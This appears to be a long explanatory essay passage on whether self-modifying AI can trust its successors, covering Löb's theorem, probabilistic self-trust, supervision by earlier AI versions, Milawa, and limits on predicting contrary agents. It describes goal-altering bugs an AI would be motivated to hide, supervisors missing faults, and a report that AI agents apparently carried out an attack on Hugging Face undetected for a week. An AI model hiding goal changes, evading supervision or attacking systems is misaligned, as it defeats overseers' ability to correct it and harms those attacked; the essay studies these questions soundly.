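Fallenstein did not dispute that this kind of analysis works, but objected that it examines one program in detail, much as a programmer checks that a loop will end because a counter goes down at each pass. In a long chain of successors, the AI would instead have to conclude that the program it is creating will reason correctly about the next one, and the Löbian obstacle applies to that conclusion.

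Suppose that the dam's new controller can also invent rules for the gates and install any rule that the formal system S proves safe. The table then needs another piece for times when the controller is running a rule of its own. The analyser can leave out an arrow from this piece to "over" only by assuming that any rule S proves safe is safe, which S cannot prove. If the analyser includes the arrow, it will be unsure about every controller of this kind.

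Steinhardt's proposal can be saved if the controller installs only rules that come with a table like the one above, and a small fixed program checks each table. This checker is far weaker than S, so S can prove that the checker approves only safe rules. The first controller could then approve an endless series of new rules without being blocked by Löb's theorem. But no later controller could adopt a rule whose safety depended on an argument that did not fit into such a table.

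Steinhardt thought that people overestimate this kind of difficulty, since similar techniques have been extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems. Another commenter was less hopeful, saying that in existing tools a human programmer works out the structure of the proof and the tool fills in the facts, just as a person chose the boundaries at 7 and 9 metres in the example above. An AI limited to structures prepared by people would have huge gaps in its abilities, while one that devised its own would be closer to the general prover that Löb's theorem concerns.

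Christiano also thought the comparison with program analysis was a bit unfair, because simple Gödel-style arguments show that nobody can prove the desired type of claim about programs that search for proofs. He added that plain proof search is an easy case, and that proofs about nearly any other framework of interest would be harder. If he is right, an AI that accepts only successors it can fully analyse will have to reject the cleverest ones.

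### One's own judgement as evidence

Christiano gave his own reason for doubting the obstacle's importance in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a later post on his blog about AI control. He observed that people trust themselves as far as they have found themselves trustworthy, without having an axiom that their beliefs are true.

*Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a post on LessWrong, describes a case where this matters. An AI relies on a deduction engine that uses a lot of energy, and it considers saving energy by guessing at random instead. The post's example is a choice between two boxes. To prove that the engine is worth keeping, the AI would have to prove that if the engine ranks box A above box B, then A is better. By Löb's theorem, it could prove this only if it could already prove that A is better.

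An agent of Christiano's kind would look at the engine's record instead. If the engine had picked the better box in 970 of the last 1,000 choices, when guessing would have been right about 500 times, the agent would have good reason to keep it, even without a proof that the engine is sound.

Christiano applied the same thinking to successors. He imagined an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. When A considers building an agent B, it estimates the expected value of a world that contains B, as it would any other quantity. Its estimates will not be predictably too high or too low, so A will give B's existence the right weight in its decision. A needs no special principle permitting it to build successors. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that they could probably hand it over safely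 to an AI that reasoned as well as people do.

This argument depends largely on the assumption that A estimates as well as people do. If people are poor judges of what a radically redesigned mind would do, A may be equally poor and make the same mistakes about B. The argument does show that Löb's theorem would not put A at an additional disadvantage.

Christiano also considered the worry that if the first AI's designers leave out some valid pattern of reasoning, the AI might regard that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. He replied that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, whether they are laws of arithmetic or laws of nature. He thought the history of logic supported this, since people have debated rules of reasoning and developed them to fit the facts.

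Fallenstein accepted this kind of learning for some purposes. In the 2013 interview, Fallenstein told MIRI that future AIs would sometimes have to rely on methods that experience has shown to work, without a full explanation of why. An AI might do this with its image processing, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not with the code that checks whether future rewrites will keep its goals.

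### Learning that one's own probability is 49%

Christiano proposed that an agent should treat its own judgements as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can overturn. We treat a good engineer's judgement this way. If she tells us that a bridge will hold, we become more confident that it will. If we then notice a crack that she has not seen, we change our minds, but we needn't think any less of her as an engineer.

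His example was the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". A reasoner that always knows its own probabilities exactly has no stable probability to give to X. Christiano's agent starts without that knowledge. Suppose it gives X a probability of 49% and then learns that it has done so. Since 49% is less than 50%, X is true, so the agent changes its mind and believes X.

An agent that deferred completely to its own probabilities could not do this. It would follow the rule

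P(X | my probability for X is 49%) = 49%.

But anyone who knows what the condition states can see that X is true, so the left-hand side should be 100%. The agent has to break the rule, and the question is whether it can still trust itself if it does.

An agent can change its mind about X and still trust its earlier judgement completely if it defers to its earlier self in a way that Elga (2006) describes in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Someone who treats an advisor as a "guru" believes what the advisor would believe if she also had that person's extra evidence. Here the advisor is the agent's earlier self, and the extra evidence is the figure of 49%. Had the earlier self known that figure, it would also have believed X.

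Christiano also gave a simpler case, in which an agent learns "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y". The agent should believe Y, because the second half of the message makes its previous opinion irrelevant, even if that opinion was reasonable.

Once the agent believes X, however, its probability for X is no longer below 50%, so X has become false. If it then learns its new probability, it should change its mind again, and it will do so every time it checks its probability. The cycle stops if X refers to a particular time. An agent that learns at one o'clock that it gave X 49% at noon can believe "my probability at noon was below 50%" from then on. Even without a fixed time, the trouble is limited to X, whereas in ordinary logic a single contradiction lets the system prove everything.

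### Why Löb's theorem does not apply to such trust

Löb's theorem needs the premise ⊢ □φ → φ, an implication that has no exceptions and that no further information can cancel. Christiano's agent believes something weaker, for example that about 95% of the statements it accepts are true and that it should reconsider any of them if it learns something relevant.

The difference is clearest when φ is 0 = 1, since the premise would then be a proof by S of its own consistency. An agent that treats its judgement as evidence does not claim that its consistency is guaranteed. If it discovered that its calculations had led it to accept 0 = 1, it would conclude that it had made a mistake.

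For a fallible agent, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at its fourth line, which combines □ψ → □φ with □φ → φ to obtain □ψ → φ. This step is invalid if □φ → φ means only that most of the statements the agent accepts are true. Suppose that the agent accepts φ whenever it accepts ψ, and that 95 in every 100 statements it accepts are true. The statements it accepts because of self-referential sentences like ψ could all be among the false 5, so the agent's accepting ψ does not imply that φ is probably true.

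Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough by itself, though. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* considers a program that believes itself to be well calibrated about every statement φ. Let B be the statement "at time T, I give φ a probability of p". The program meets the condition if, for every p,

P(B and φ) = p × P(B).

When p is 1, the program is certain that if it is certain of φ, then φ is true. This is Löb's premise again, and the post's author thought the program would become certain of every statement.

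The post then considers a program that allows for a small error, so that the factor p may be off by up to 0.01 in either direction. It leaves open whether this leads to a contradiction, but its author suggested in the comments that refusing to believe anything with a probability of 1 might be enough to avoid one. Christiano's defence therefore works for an agent that always leaves some room for error, but may fail for one that is ever certain.

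### What Christiano could not yet explain

Christiano did not claim to know how to build an agent that trusts itself in this way. In 2013 he had conceded that no formal framework yet captured such reasoning, though he assumed a natural one existed and thought the record so far was reason for optimism. He was happy for an agent to form justified beliefs about its own methods by generalising from experience, without proving anything about them, but he thought nobody yet fully understood this process.

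Christiano's later post on stable self-improvement left similar gaps. He said it was still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and what it knows once it has learned this. He also wanted to understand how the output of a reasoning process could count as evidence because of how the process works, and not only because it has been right before.

Researchers have since proposed partial answers. For example, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to mathematical sentences that makes them perfectly consistent in the limit. Christiano tried a more practical approach in *Learning and logic*, another post on his blog. In his scheme, one program learns to assign probabilities to logical sentences, and a second program learns to find inconsistencies in them. For any sentences φ and ψ, for instance, the probabilities should satisfy

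P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

The first program receives a penalty whenever the second finds it breaking such a rule. Christiano called the scheme far from satisfactory, because the second program will always find some inconsistency and he knew of no principled way to direct it towards the ones that matter. He also said it was not clear to him that any clean theory of such reasoning exists.

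The same post raises a difficulty that also affects Christiano's account of self-trust. People can train a program on logical sentences that are easy enough to check, then hope it does equally well on sentences too complex for anyone to check. Christiano was sceptical, because nobody could tell whether the program was succeeding on the complex ones. An agent's record of its own judgement has the same weakness, because it comes from questions whose answers the agent eventually found out. It may be weak evidence of how well the agent can judge a successor much cleverer than itself.

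## The view that only proof gives enough confidence for repeated self-modification

Fallenstein agreed with Steinhardt that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the Löbian obstacle, but thought such reasoning too unreliable for an AI that rewrites itself many times. Being right 999 times in 1,000 is excellent for most purposes, but an AI that has to be right a billion times in a row must be far more reliable. The only way Fallenstein knew to achieve this was to have a computer check formal proofs.

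### An emulated person who edits his own mind

In the 2013 exchange, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer simulation of his brain detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent to save the world, while keeping Steinhardt's values. It tries to make billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to judge which ones are safe.

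Fallenstein expected one of two results. The emulation might fail, ending up with very different values or ceasing to work. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning cannot supply it, and stop long before the billionth change. She said a convincing case for the emulation's success would move her towards the view that Löb's theorem matters little in practice. Steinhardt did not offer one, but replied that this was not a good description of their disagreement and that his real complaint was the lack of concrete examples to motivate the work on Löb's theorem.

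One commenter on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper thought people were evidence that human-quality reasoning is good enough for repeated self-modification, since they constantly make small changes to themselves and mostly keep their goals. Yudkowsky answered that people do not show this, because they do not make billions of such changes in sequence. He used "self-modification" to mean deliberately editing one's own low-level algorithms, which excludes changing one's diet to think better.

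Fallenstein told MIRI that even large changes of opinion are small compared with a redesign of the brain. People adopt or reject environmentalism, but they don't become "triangularists" who believe it is a moral duty to make every tool triangular. A redesigned mind might acquire values that strange.

Another commenter pointed out that humanity has gone through a great many genetic and cultural changes without any proofs. Someone replied that many people of earlier ages would consider us monstrous. Humanity's history therefore shows that a long series of unproved changes can produce capable minds, but the emulation also wants to keep its original values.

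The law professor Peter Salib expects many AI systems to act like an emulation that stops modifying itself because it cannot trust its next version. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he imagines a paper-clip-making AI that builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new AI then takes apart the first one's hardware. Giving both systems the same goal may not help, because they would still compete if each got credit only for the paper clips it made itself. Salib concludes that an AI that foresees this danger and cannot yet prevent it has good reason not to improve itself. His argument rests on the general difficulty of giving a capable system the right goals, so it would hold even if Löb's theorem were false.

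### How much error a long series allows

Suppose that each change has the same probability p of ruining the AI's goals, that the errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them later. The probability that all of n changes go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to be at least 99%, p can be at most about 0.01/n. With a billion changes, the risk per change can therefore be at most about 1 in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave to MIRI. With thirty changes, the limit is about 1 in 3,000.

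To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure, because a system with a failure rate of p would pass that many trials only about 5% of the time.

| Number of changes | Allowed risk per change | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
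| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

A reasoner who makes one mistake in 10,000 judgements would have a 99.7% chance of getting through thirty changes without a mistake, but would make about 100,000 mistakes over a billion changes.

Fallenstein also argued that testing would be inadequate however many trials were run. An early rewrite has to give the intended results even after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the resources of such an AI. The AI therefore has to reason abstractly about situations quite unlike any it can test, and be extremely confident in its conclusions.

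### When the errors are related

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the AI judges every change by the same method, which has a 0.5% chance of being flawed. A flawed method ruins the AI's goals at the first change, while a sound one never does. The probability of success is then 99.5%, however many changes the AI makes. If each change had its own independent 0.5% risk, the probability of success would fall to 86% after thirty changes and to almost zero after 3,000.

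If the axioms are true and the checker works, every theorem is true, so relying on a million proofs is hardly riskier than relying on one. A defender of MIRI's research described its aim as a billion successive changes, none with a significant independent chance of disaster, and called proofs an obvious place to start.

Steinhardt thought there were other ways to achieve this. He suggested using a martingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out how this might apply. Let X measure the AI's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. The AI makes a change only if the expected value of X afterwards is at least as high as its present value. (Strictly speaking, this makes X a submartingale.)

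The probability that X never reaches 0 is then at least X₀, its starting value. Since X cannot exceed 1, its expected value at any later time t is at most the probability that it is still above 0. Under the AI's rule, that expected value is also at least X₀. So

X₀ ≤ E[X(t)] ≤ P(X(t) > 0),

however large t is. An AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever.

The AI can still take risks, but it must offset each one with an improvement. Starting from 0.99, it may accept a 0.5% risk of catastrophe if a successful change would raise X to about 0.995. The next change can then carry a risk of at most about 0.5%, because X cannot rise above 1. In effect, the AI's total risk is limited, but it can take a large part of that risk early on a change that makes later changes safer. Steinhardt suggested that the improvement might be new information that the AI could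 use to reduce future risks.

Fallenstein thought this was more a restatement of the problem than a solution, because it does not explain how to keep X from falling. Steinhardt answered that a restatement can be valuable if it suggests new approaches. Another participant asked where the guarantees would come from, since a change of circumstances could invalidate earlier test results. Fallenstein later told MIRI that the idea allows slightly larger risks at some steps but still requires extreme confidence at most of them. This confidence is needed because a billion changes have to share a total risk of about 1%.

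However, the risks do not have to be equal. A commenter noted that if they were 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total would stay below 2% no matter how long the series lasted. Someone else asked what would make them fall so quickly. A cleverer successor might well check its own changes better than its predecessor did, but if it has inherited a mistaken goal, it has no obvious reason to correct it.

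### Tens of improvements

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano disputed the number of changes, calling talk of billions misleading and suggesting tens at most. He argued that bugs are not catastrophic before AI systems do most AI design work, and that once they do, a few more improvements will make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13 (1.3¹⁰). Thirty would multiply it by about 2,600, and a risk of 1 in 3,000 at each step would be tolerable over that many improvements.

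An AI that finds many small improvements can save them up and install them together. Christiano calculated that waiting for a 30% gain would slow the AI by less than 25%. Even if the whole gain were available from the start, an AI that waited to install it would run at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the improved speed.

Putting a million small changes into one package gives supervisors one thing to test thoroughly instead of a million, although it does not remove the mistakes in the changes. Christiano pointed out that ordinary software releases also combine many small features without being overwhelmingly likely to fail, and that related changes tend to fail together.

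He thought ordinary testing could provide fairly high confidence. The bug that worried him most would change what the AI was trying to achieve while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, giving the AI a motive to hide it. He expected designers to find this kind of bug much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of the AI could also watch a new version at work, listen to its arguments and evaluate its results, which is easiest when the new version is only slightly better. He thought an unforeseen situation was unlikely to defeat several supervising systems at once.

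That last point depends on how similar the supervisors are. If two supervisors each miss 1 fault in 100 and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. If they tend to miss the same faults, as successive versions of one AI may well do, together they miss about 1 in 100. Related errors therefore make additional supervisors less useful, even though they make a long series of changes safer.

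In 2026, developers who use AI systems to help build new ones rely on tests and supervision, much as Christiano proposed. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI (2026) describes in *Research acceleration* an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks while people set the priorities. Both companies publish system cards, which report how new models performed in safety tests. However, supervision does not always catch problems in time. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably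 carried out the attack. It discovered this a week after the attack ended.

### What the tests may miss

Christiano's post changed Fallenstein's mind about much of this. In a later reply, she moved significantly towards a plan that starts with an AI as good as people at mathematical philosophy. The AI would improve itself in tens of steps until it was perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable as a person, then invent a way of making decisions that is reliable enough for the much longer series of rewrites to come. Fallenstein also accepted that earlier versions need not prevent every bug in later ones, as long as they can find and fix the harmful ones.

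She still doubted whether people could build a suitable first AI in time. They would need good reason to believe that it was really pursuing the goals they had given it, and that it would reason correctly about surprising problems nobody had tested it on. Yudkowsky worried more about the goals, and Fallenstein about the reasoning.

According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky at first thought that a demanding test of ability would settle most of the question about reasoning. If an AI proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful, he expected it to keep its goals, good or bad, as it improved itself. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems does not exercise every kind of reasoning the AI will need. For example, the AI might discover that the concepts used to state its goals do not fit the world, and then have to decide what those goals mean.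 It might also have a tendency towards bad philosophy that tests miss because it appears too rarely, or only when a cleverer successor suggests the wrong idea. Nobody can watch a hundred AIs go through the whole process and count how many turn out well. Fallenstein said her examples shifted Yudkowsky's view considerably.

People also face problems they have never been tested on, but Fallenstein thought natural selection was much better than human engineers at making robust systems. She gave the example of animals that live successfully in cities. An engineered mind might match people in every test and still lack this robustness. Christiano replied that her difficult cases came down to making good predictions about the world, and he did not think an AI was especially likely to fail at them. Neither had evidence from an AI of the kind they were discussing.

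Fallenstein still wanted something very like proof wherever a mistake would be catastrophic. For instance, an AI that needed a reliable database program could choose the algorithms by informal judgement and then prove that the finished program met its specification.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

Fallenstein also discussed Milawa, a working theorem prover that relies on proofs to replace part of itself. According to ACL2's documentation page *Milawa*, the process starts with a simple proof checker, A. Milawa uses A to verify a more powerful checker, B, then uses B to verify C, and so on.

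Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how each replacement works. Before installing a new checker, the user has to prove a "fidelity claim" about it. For every formula φ,

if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts.

The current checker examines the proof of this claim. If it accepts the proof, the program's command loop can switch to the new checker. Milawa repeats this process up to an eleventh level, where the checker can accept a whole sequence of operations as one step. The original checker would need a very long proof to reach the same conclusion.

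This process avoids the Löbian obstacle. Let □φ mean that the original checker accepts some proof of φ. The fidelity claim then has the form Accepts(φ) → □φ, like the first step in the argument about the dam's successor. The dam's program also had to prove □φ → φ, but no Milawa checker has to. The command loop records φ as a theorem once the current checker accepts a proof of it. The loop is outside the logic, and switching checkers does not change it. Because every fidelity claim refers to the original checker, the system does not get weaker with each replacement, unlike in the series from S₅ to S₀.

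People have reasons from outside Milawa to believe what it proves. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a prover with a more expressive logic, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 1,700-line core follows that logic. They also proved that the software running the core executes it correctly. This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem because Milawa did not have to prove its own soundness.

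The drawback is that no later checker can prove anything that the original could not prove in principle. Milawa's proofs become shorter, but switching checkers never adds an axiom. Fallenstein thought that a small protected layer, which only people could modify, would probably be enough for an AI that helped programmers with low-level tasks. She considered it a poor design for an AI acting in the world, because it assumes a fixed boundary between the AI and everything else. Milawa has no command that lets it rewrite its own command loop, but an AI that could operate other machines might find a way to rewrite its protected layer.

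### What a proof leaves open

Davis and Myreen's theorem extends only to a mathematical model of the processor's instructions. Whether a particular chip matches that model is a question for physics, which they call an inexact science. Fallenstein made a similar point to MIRI with the example of a cosmic ray striking a transistor. She proposed proving how the AI would behave on ideal hardware, then using probabilistic reasoning and error correction to make the same behaviour extremely likely on real hardware. Her design for a self-modifying AI therefore also needs some heuristic reasoning.

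A proof about the outside world also depends on a model of that world. The proof that the dam's water stays below the top assumed that the river raises the water level by at most 1 metre an hour. If a storm raises it by 3 metres an hour, open gates that lower it by 2 metres an hour cannot keep up. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the river is now false.

The specification can be wrong even when the model is right. If it requires only that the water stay below the top of the dam, a controller may satisfy it by keeping the gates open all the time, which would empty the reservoir and flood the town downstream. Checking the proof would not reveal this problem, because the designers left the town out of the specification.

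Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Fallenstein for MIRI, objected that formal verification scales badly, partly because writing a correct specification takes people so many hours. Fallenstein expected future AIs to be cleverer than people and never to tire of the work. She also thought designers could give an AI mathematical intuitions that were easy to turn into formal proofs. This may answer the objection that finding proofs takes too much work, but it does not ensure that the specification includes everything that matters.

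If there is a 2% chance that the specification leaves out something vital, the overall probability of success cannot be much above 98%, however many proofs the AI checks. The standard of 1 in 100 billion can therefore apply only to whether each change meets the specification. Proof still prevents the 2% risk from growing with every change, as long as the AI keeps the same specification.

Researchers have also looked for guarantees that do not require a proof of safety. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues (2024) consider estimating an upper limit on the probability that an AI will violate a given safety specification in its current situation. A guardrail could calculate this limit while the AI is running and block actions that are too risky. This method could allow for uncertainty about how the world works, but someone would still have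 to write the right specification.

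## Predicting an agent that acts against the prediction

A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm has to predict an agent's behaviour without a proof. Turing's program D defeats any predictor that gives definite answers, whatever method the predictor uses, by running it and doing the opposite. But a forecast of 60% isn't a definite answer, and few agents outside computer science can run a copy of their predictor. In the 1960s philosophers began to argue about whether a person could do what D does. In the 1980s statisticians found a version of D's strategy that works against probabilities, and in the 1990s they found a way for the forecaster to resist it.

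### Scriven's contrary agent

Suppose Clara's brother tries to predict each evening whether she will go out or stay in. Going out is worth 10 points to her, staying in is worth 7, and proving her brother wrong is worth another 5. If he predicts that she will go out, she gets 12 points by staying in and only 10 by going out. If he predicts that she will stay in, she gets 15 by going out and 7 by staying in. So she prefers to do the opposite of whatever he predicts.

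A contrary agent learns or computes a prediction of its act and then does something else. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such a person "contrapredictive". His condition is that surprising the predictor must be worth more to the person than the largest difference in value between the options. Clara meets this condition, because surprising the predictor is worth 5 to her and the largest difference is 3.

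Scriven started from self-defeating predictions in politics, such as George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the 1948 American presidential election. Psychologists already accepted that announcing a prediction can make it false. Scriven made the stronger claim that in some situations nobody can make a reliable prediction, even in secret.

He assumed that Clara knows all the information her brother is using and has time to work out its consequences before she chooses. Suppose the information implies that she will go out. Clara can work this out too, so she stays in, and the information has implied something false. The same happens if it implies that she will stay in. Her brother's information must therefore either contain an error or imply no prediction. Working out a prediction and then reversing it doesn't help him, because Clara can reproduce the reversal.

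The argument also covers heuristic prediction. Scriven gave the example of an experienced doctor who can predict the course of an illness without being able to explain how. If Clara's brother has such a knack, he needs a trial period to find out whether it works. Once he knows it does, Clara may know it too, and she can look for somebody with the same knack and do the opposite of what that person expects. Scriven concluded that a predictor with a mysterious skill can succeed only while it stays mysterious.

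An observer might still predict that Clara will do something other than what her brother predicts. Unless she is set on surprising the observer too, this rules out one option, which is enough to predict her choice if she has two options but not if she has ten.

### Whether both of them can finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the proof has a hidden assumption, that Clara and her brother can each do enough calculation against the other. They call this the "Compatibility Premise". The proof gives Clara enough time to reproduce her brother's calculation, but it also has to give him enough time to finish it. If he fails only because he ran out of time, a faster brother might have succeeded, and Clara is not unpredictable in principle.

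A simple case shows how it can fail. Suppose Clara's brother predicts her by going through her reasoning step by step, and she finds out his prediction by going through his. Each needs one step more than the other takes. If she has time for 1,000 steps, he needs 1,001, but then she needs 1,002. They can't each take more steps than the other, so at least one will not finish. If only he finishes, she cannot discover what he predicted, and he is right. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess.

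Lewis and Richardson thought that people accept the premise by accident because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any given Clara there could be a brother who does enough to predict her, and for any given brother there could be a Clara who does enough to avoid him. It can also mean that a single pair could both do enough against each other, which does not follow from the first meaning. Lewis and Richardson agreed that for every predictor there is some agent it cannot predict, but they saw no reason to believe in the agent Scriven wanted, which no predictor could predict.

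Turing's proof also shows only that each predictor has some agent that defeats it, since D is built to defeat a particular H. Clara has to decide by the evening, but D has no deadline and H always finishes eventually, so D can wait for H's answer.

Lewis and Richardson considered giving her the same advantage, by letting her postpone her choice until she had calculated as much as she needed. They argued that if such an agent is possible, so is a predictor with the same freedom. If the two met, either both would finish calculating, as the Compatibility Premise requires, or neither ever would. They did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

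Their objection is much weaker when the predictor uses a rule of thumb. If Clara's brother always predicts that she will do what she did the evening before, she can reproduce his prediction in a moment. An agent can usually copy a quick method without much computation, so the predictor has to rely on the agent not knowing the method.

### Predictions that the agent learns

If Clara's brother tells her his prediction, she doesn't have to calculate anything. Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, avoid the race between predictor and agent in this way. In their version, the predictor must commit to a prediction at a fixed time before the action, and the agent then learns it.

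The agent can be a very simple machine. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, and green when the prediction is red. Nobody can feed this box a correct prediction, even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of its wiring.

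The predictor has enough information to predict the box. Suppose it prints "red" whenever it cannot find a correct answer. It can then know in advance that the box will flash green, but it cannot correctly print "green", because the box would then flash red. If it writes "green" on a second slip of paper and hides it, that prediction is correct. Rummens and Cuypers make a similar point about an observer outside the universe, who could predict both the printed answer and the box's response without affecting either. The limit therefore applies to what a predictor can truthfully announce to the agent, and it leaves open how much the predictor can know.

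Philosophers have mostly discussed this "paradox of predictability" for what it might imply about determinism and free will. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst notes that there is strictly no paradox, since logic rules out a perfect predictor whose prediction reaches a working device of this kind, just as it rules out Turing's H. He still wants an explanation of why the predictor and the device cannot coexist. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further, arguing that the puzzle has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. None of these positions gives a reason to doubt that the box could be predicted if the prediction were kept from it in a sealed envelope.

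It may be harder to be sure that people will always do the opposite. One objection to Scriven was that if we knew everything about a man, he would have to do what we predicted. Scriven proposed an experiment in which someone guesses aloud whether the man will turn his head left or right, and the man turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the man can be nearly certain that he has defied at least one that did.

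It can be hard to use a prediction while keeping it secret. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver learns from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven advised anyone with secret information that predicts an opponent well to save it for a very large gain, because acting on it reveals it.

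Much of what we predict is unaffected by our predictions. Ismael contrasts one such case, the effect of lower temperatures on the tides in New Zealand, with elections and the stock market, where people constantly react to one another's predictions.

### Putnam's argument against a universal forecaster

Clara and the box defeat definite predictions. In 1963 Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against methods that give probabilities instead. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to set out a formal logic for learning from experience. Putnam held that such a method should eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry out the method. He proved that no method meets both requirements.

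Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Solomonoff induction*. For any computable method that uses the weather so far to give a probability of rain for the next day, we can construct a sequence in which each day is rainy if the method gives rain a probability of 50% or less, and dry otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence by running the method, so the sequence has a computable pattern. Yet the method never gives a probability above 50% to the weather that occurs.

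For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives rain a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) after k rainy days out of t. Its first forecast is 1/2, so we make the first day rainy. Its second is 2/3, so we make the second day dry. The next four forecasts are 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, and the weather is rainy, dry, rainy and dry. An obvious pattern, alternating rainy and dry days, therefore defeats the rule. If we improve the rule to detect alternation, the construction produces a different sequence that defeats the improved rule.

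Statisticians often penalise a forecast by −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is 0 when q is 100%, 1 when q is 50%, and larger when q is lower. On Putnam's sequence, the method has a total penalty of at least 1,000 after 1,000 days, while a forecaster that happened to use the program generating the sequence would have a total penalty of 0.

A forecaster can still do nearly as well as the best of many known methods. Suppose it averages the forecasts of 1,000 methods, weighting them equally at first. After each day, it shifts weight towards the methods that gave a higher probability to what happened. A general bound in Sterkenburg's chapter implies that its total penalty will exceed that of the best method by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, on every possible sequence, however long.

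The average would meet Putnam's requirement if it could include every computable method. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an idealised forecaster based on this idea, but no computer can carry it out. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that Putnam's argument applies again to any computable approximation, because the approximation will fail to learn some computable sequence.

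This limit is milder than the one in the halting proof. H gives a wrong answer about D, whereas a forecaster who says 50% every day gets a penalty of exactly 1 each time and is never confidently wrong. Putnam's sequence can prevent a forecaster from doing better than a coin toss, though a cautious forecaster need not do worse. Ordinary weather does not follow the sequence, because rain does not depend on the forecast, but an agent that reads the forecasts can follow it deliberately.

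### No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

Suppose Clara's brother now announces a probability that she will go out, and she goes out if he announces less than 50% and stays home otherwise. Her case is like Christiano's sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability", except that each announcement determines only what she does that evening.

If her brother says 30% on a hundred evenings, she goes out on all of them. If he says 50% or 70%, she never goes out. Since she either always or never goes out after a given forecast, only forecasts of 0% and 100% could match her behaviour, but those miss by 100 percentage points. He therefore cannot be calibrated. The least bad forecast is 50%, which misses by 50 percentage points every time.

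The statistician A. Philip Dawid gave this example in 1985, with rain in place of Clara, in a comment on a one-page paper by Oakes (1985), *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Oakes had answered a question that Dawid raised. Dawid had proved in 1982 that forecasters whose probabilities obey the usual laws must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any of them could be calibrated no matter what happened, but he had not ruled it out.

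Oakes ruled it out by making the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most ½, it rains with probability x + ½. If x is greater than ½, it rains with probability 1 − x. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 30%. No forecast x gives a chance of rain equal to x, so the frequencies never match the forecasts. A forecaster facing this weather would be wrongly certain of being calibrated in the long run.

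These examples work against any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, whether or not the rule involves proof. The limit on prediction therefore applies to probabilities as well as definite answers, as long as the forecaster is deterministic and has to be calibrated against every possible opponent.

### Choosing the forecast at random

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) found that forecasters can escape this result by randomising. They describe forecasting as a game against Nature. Any method that does not randomise will fail on some sequence of events, but a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies, whatever Nature does.

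A simple method shows why this is possible. Clara's brother keeps a separate record for each forecast he uses. He has said 40% on many evenings and 60% on many others. Clara has gone out 10 more times than the 40% forecasts implied and 10 fewer times than the 60% forecasts implied. He tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 60% for tonight, and Clara has to decide what to do before she sees the result.

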